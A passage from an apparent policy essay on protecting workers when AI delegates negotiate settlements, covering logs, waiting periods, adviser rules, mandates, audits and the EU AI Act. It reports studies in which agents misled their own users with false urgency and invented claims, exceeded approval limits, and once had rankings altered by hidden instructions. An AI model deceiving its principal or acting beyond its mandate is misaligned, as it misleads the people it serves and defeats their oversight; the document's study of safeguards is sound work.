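### Written offers

*Reason* also quotes the ABA task force's recommendation that prosecutors put all plea offers, including rejected ones, in writing and file them with the court. In *Frye*, the Supreme Court had already suggested written offers to prevent later disputes about what a lawyer had relayed to the client. Judges could also see from written offers whether a prosecutor had threatened a heavier charge during the bargaining. There is little direct evidence on whether written offers lead to fairer pleas.

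Recording negotiations is a safeguard that is easier to apply to software than to people. Human lawyers may bargain in a corridor and write down only the result, while a system that runs AI delegates can save every message automatically. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a proposal about agents that act inside a user's online accounts, recommends giving users logs of what the agent did, when it acted and under what authorisation.

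But a complete record can include false claims, such as the employer's delegate falsely saying that a trial would cost the employer only $6,000. The log may help the worker prove later that the employer misled her, provided she can get it and someone has time to read it. Records can also make the imbalance worse if only the employer keeps them. After 1,000 settlements, it would know how little workers usually accept. A public register of anonymous offers and payments would give workers some of the same information.

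### Time to reflect

Time limits on plea offers make it harder for a defendant to check the evidence or get a second opinion. Civil law has more precise rules on time limits than criminal law. In the United States, an employer that asks a worker aged 40 or over to give up age-discrimination claims must usually give her at least 21 days to consider the agreement, or 45 days if the offer is part of a group redundancy programme. After signing, she has seven days to revoke the agreement, and the employer cannot shorten this period. The employer must also advise her in writing to consult a lawyer. Different timing rules apply once she has filed a claim.

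The sanction is unusually strong because an employer that skips the waiting period can pay for a release and still be sued. In *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998), an employee was given 14 days to consider the agreement and no chance to revoke it. The Supreme Court let her sue for age discrimination without first returning the $6,258 her employer had paid her.

AI delegates can finish a negotiation in seconds, so a waiting period is easy to add without slowing the bargaining. The worker could use it to consult a union or ask a different AI system to review the deal. However, a worker who needs rent money this week may not be able to wait 28 days. One solution is to make the employer immediately pay any amount it admits owing, whether or not she signs. If it admits owing $4,000, she can pay her rent while she considers the rest.

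A waiting period also fails if the worker doesn't know about it. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* that agents in simulated negotiations pressed their own users with unsupported claims of urgency 2.5% of the time. One agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The settlement platform, rather than the worker's agent, should therefore tell the worker about the waiting period.

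### Independent advice and court approval

In Great Britain, an employee usually cannot give up statutory employment claims in a private settlement agreement without advice from a relevant independent adviser, such as a lawyer or a certified trade-union official. The adviser must be insured and must explain the agreement's terms and effect, including how it affects the employee's ability to go to an employment tribunal. Employers commonly pay toward the cost of this advice. Acas, the public body that helps resolve employment disputes, recommends allowing at least ten days to consider the offer.

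The rule ensures that the worker hears about the rights she is giving up, but the adviser does not have to tell her whether the payment is good. The adviser would help her more by also giving her an estimate of her claim's merits value and the typical payment in similar cases. An AI system could prepare both figures cheaply, but it would not count as an adviser under current law, and one supplied by the employer would not be independent either.

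Some settlements also need a judge's approval. Courts commonly review settlements for children, who cannot protect their own interests. In US federal class actions, where a few people sue on behalf of many, a judge may approve a settlement only after finding it fair, reasonable and adequate. The judge considers whether the lawyers represented the class well, whether the sides negotiated at arm's length, and the costs and risks of a trial.

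Court review can block unfair settlements, as it did in *Lynn's Food Stores v. United States* (1982). The US labour department had concluded that a company owed its workers more than $10,000 in back wages and damages. The company went directly to the workers and persuaded 14 of them to give up their claims for a share of $1,000. They had no lawyers, and some did not speak English. A federal appeals court refused to approve the agreements. It held that workers can settle such federal wage claims only under the labour department's supervision or with a court's approval of a fair and reasonable compromise. Other courts have since allowed some private settlements of genuine disputes about hours or pay.

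The refusal protected the workers because an official estimate of the debt already existed. Judges often have much less to go on, because both sides want approval once they have settled and may not point out the deal's weaknesses. Judges also could not review every small settlement that software produces. An employer whose system settles with 1,000 workers separately may avoid the scrutiny a class action would bring. A court could treat these settlements as a group, inspect the instructions the employer gave the system, and review a random sample of the payments.

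### Human sign-off

An obvious way to keep people in control is to require the principal's approval before a settlement takes effect. Anthropic is also considering how often a delegate should consult its principal. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company, which declined to comment to the newspaper, had asked law firms how lawyers pursue their clients' interests while respecting fair outcomes. According to Colliander's (2026) summary of the story, *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Anthropic was also weighing how suspicious its agents should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, describes the aim as developing "negotiation norms".

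*Choose Your Agent* tested how much control people want and what they lose by keeping it. In it, 243 people played the three-person chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. Each person played one game with an AI advisor, one with an AI coach and one with an AI delegate, all based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could ignore the AI on any turn, but they could not veto the delegate's decision once they used it.

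| Help available | Share of the maximum gain that groups achieved | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 54% | 21% |
| Advisor | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

People preferred the advisor, but groups did best with the delegate, although their advantage over groups without AI was not statistically significant after correcting for tests of three kinds of help. Delegates tended to propose large, uneven trades that benefited both sides. With the advisor, people sent the recommended offer unchanged only 71% of the time, and their edits made the trades more conventional. The researchers suggest a "veto window", a short period in which users can cancel a delegate's decision.

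Human control may therefore lead the parties to miss good trades. A dispute about one sum of money offers few such trades, and the greater danger is that the worker approves a bad payment because she doesn't understand it.

Pan and colleagues examined this danger in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent had only written instructions, while in others, another AI model played a user who advised the agent and had to approve the final deal. Agents with an active user got 13.7% more on average. The gain disappeared if the user only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you". An opening consultation followed by passive replies produced about half the gain.

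The agents also gave users false information. In 14.3% of the negotiations with an active user, the agent misreported the talks, claimed to have done something it had not, or invented a reason to hurry. The rate ranged from 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent pushed the buyer to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Giving users false information did not lead to better terms.

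A worker's signature thus has the same weakness as a defendant's answers to a judge, because each person relies on what someone else has told them. The approval screen should show the employer's offer, copied from the log, next to the merits value and an estimate of what the worker could expect from a trial. The delegate's summary should be optional reading.

### Signed mandates

According to Colliander's summary, Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Several technical proposals would let computers verify such a document, usually called a mandate. In *Mandato* (2026), the mandate identifies the principal and the agent, defines what the agent may do and for how long, and carries the principal's digital signature. Linking the records of the agent's actions makes later changes to those records easier to detect. *Agent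 Authenticator* (2026) adds a list of actions that need fresh human approval. Each time the agent acts, the other side can check whether the action is within the agent's mandate and whether a person approved it.

Companies are already building related systems for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which links a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction. It also describes systems from Visa and from OpenAI and Stripe that identify agents or standardise their purchases.

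The worker's mandate might let her delegate accept $7,000 or more, require her approval for anything between $6,000 and $7,000, and rule out anything lower. Delegates do not reliably follow such limits when they are only written as instructions. In Liu's tests, delegates closed deals or shared protected documents without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. When the principal raised her minimum during the talks, 13% of the later agreements met only the old minimum. A separate program that blocked unauthorised steps prevented nearly all of one model's unauthorised deals, but did not stop the delegate from revealing its limits in conversation.

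The mandate can also reveal a party's limits. If the employer's delegate has to read it to check that the worker's delegate has authority, it will learn that $7,000 is enough to close the deal. The system should therefore confirm only that an offer is within the mandate.

Even a perfect mandate proves only that the worker authorised the deal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the technology behind agent markets, notes that payment authorisation protects the agreed terms but not the process that led to them. In one test it describes, hidden instructions changed how a shopping agent ranked products, even though the agent used Google's payment system. Similarly, a worker who believes her claim is worth $4,000 may sign a mandate to accept $3,500. Her delegate can then follow the mandate exactly and still give up more than half of the merits value.

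### Disclosing the quality of the agent

In Project Deal, participants with the weaker model got worse prices without noticing, so users may need someone else to tell them how good their agent is. A rating could show what share of the settlement range an agent wins against standard opponents and how often it breaks its instructions.

Anthropic's later experiment, Project Swap, suggests that such a rating should cover the model as well as the instructions. The researchers told half of the agents to be ruthless and the others to also help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku, the cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus had an effect six times as large. The researchers compared AI agents with stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. They suggested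 that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

The Swap result is also relevant to Anthropic's work on norms. If a rule to consider the other side's interests made a principal only 0.02 worse off, the principal would lose very little. In a wage dispute, though, the rule could cost the employer $1,500, the gap between $6,500 and the merits value. An employer could avoid that cost by choosing a supplier without the rule, so one company's voluntary standard would protect the worker only if her employer used that company's agents.

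Disclosure also helps only people who can act on it. A worker may learn that her free AI agent will probably get her $5,100 and a better one would get her $6,500, but be unable to afford the better one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two stronger remedies: giving everyone a basic agent, and using credentials to match agents only with others of similar ability. Matching could leave the worker nobody to negotiate with if her employer used an expensive agent, unless the employer had to switch to a weaker one or buy her a better one. The floor would raise her $5,100 to $6,400 with either agent.

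### The EU AI Act

European law will soon regulate some AI mediators. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The category also includes systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation or arbitration. According to a recital, an explanatory note in the Act, this applies to dispute-resolution bodies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

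The duties for this category of high-risk system were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Suppliers will have to manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and meet accuracy standards.

These rules may reach the wrong systems. An AI mediator that estimates what a court would award probably counts as high-risk, because it applies the law to the facts. One that only splits the difference between the two sides' limits may not, although its proposals depend more on what each side can fall back on without a deal. The high-risk category also seems to exclude an AI delegate that bargains for one party, since no court or dispute-resolution body uses it. Even a mediator covered by the rules could offer workers less when they are desperate, despite keeping good logs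 and having a human supervisor.

### Audits that swap the fallbacks

A direct way to check for this is to give a system the same dispute twice, swapping how much each side would lose by going to trial instead of settling at the merits value. In the wage example, the worker would lose $5,000 and the employer $2,000. After the swap, a trial would leave the worker with $6,000 and cost the employer $13,000, while the debt and the evidence stay the same.

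A mediator that splits the range equally would propose $6,500 in the first version and $9,500 in the second, a difference due entirely to the fallbacks. A mediator that aims for the merits value would propose $8,000 both times, which is within both ranges. A mediator that always proposed $6,500 would also pass, so the auditor also has to vary the debt and try a false claim.

Plea bargaining has no good counterpart to such an audit. Liang and Xu similarly recommend auditing agents before people delegate to them, and asking whether those people would have authorised the resulting deals.

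In a real dispute, a mediator might infer that the worker is desperate from a message sent at two in the morning or a question about how soon the money would arrive, so the auditor should add such hints to some versions of the test case while leaving the figures unchanged. Each version needs many runs because the same system can give different answers. Delegates are harder to audit than a mediator because the settlement depends on both sides' agents and the employer may refuse to hand over its own. A regulator could require access, or test each delegate against a standard set of opponents and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.
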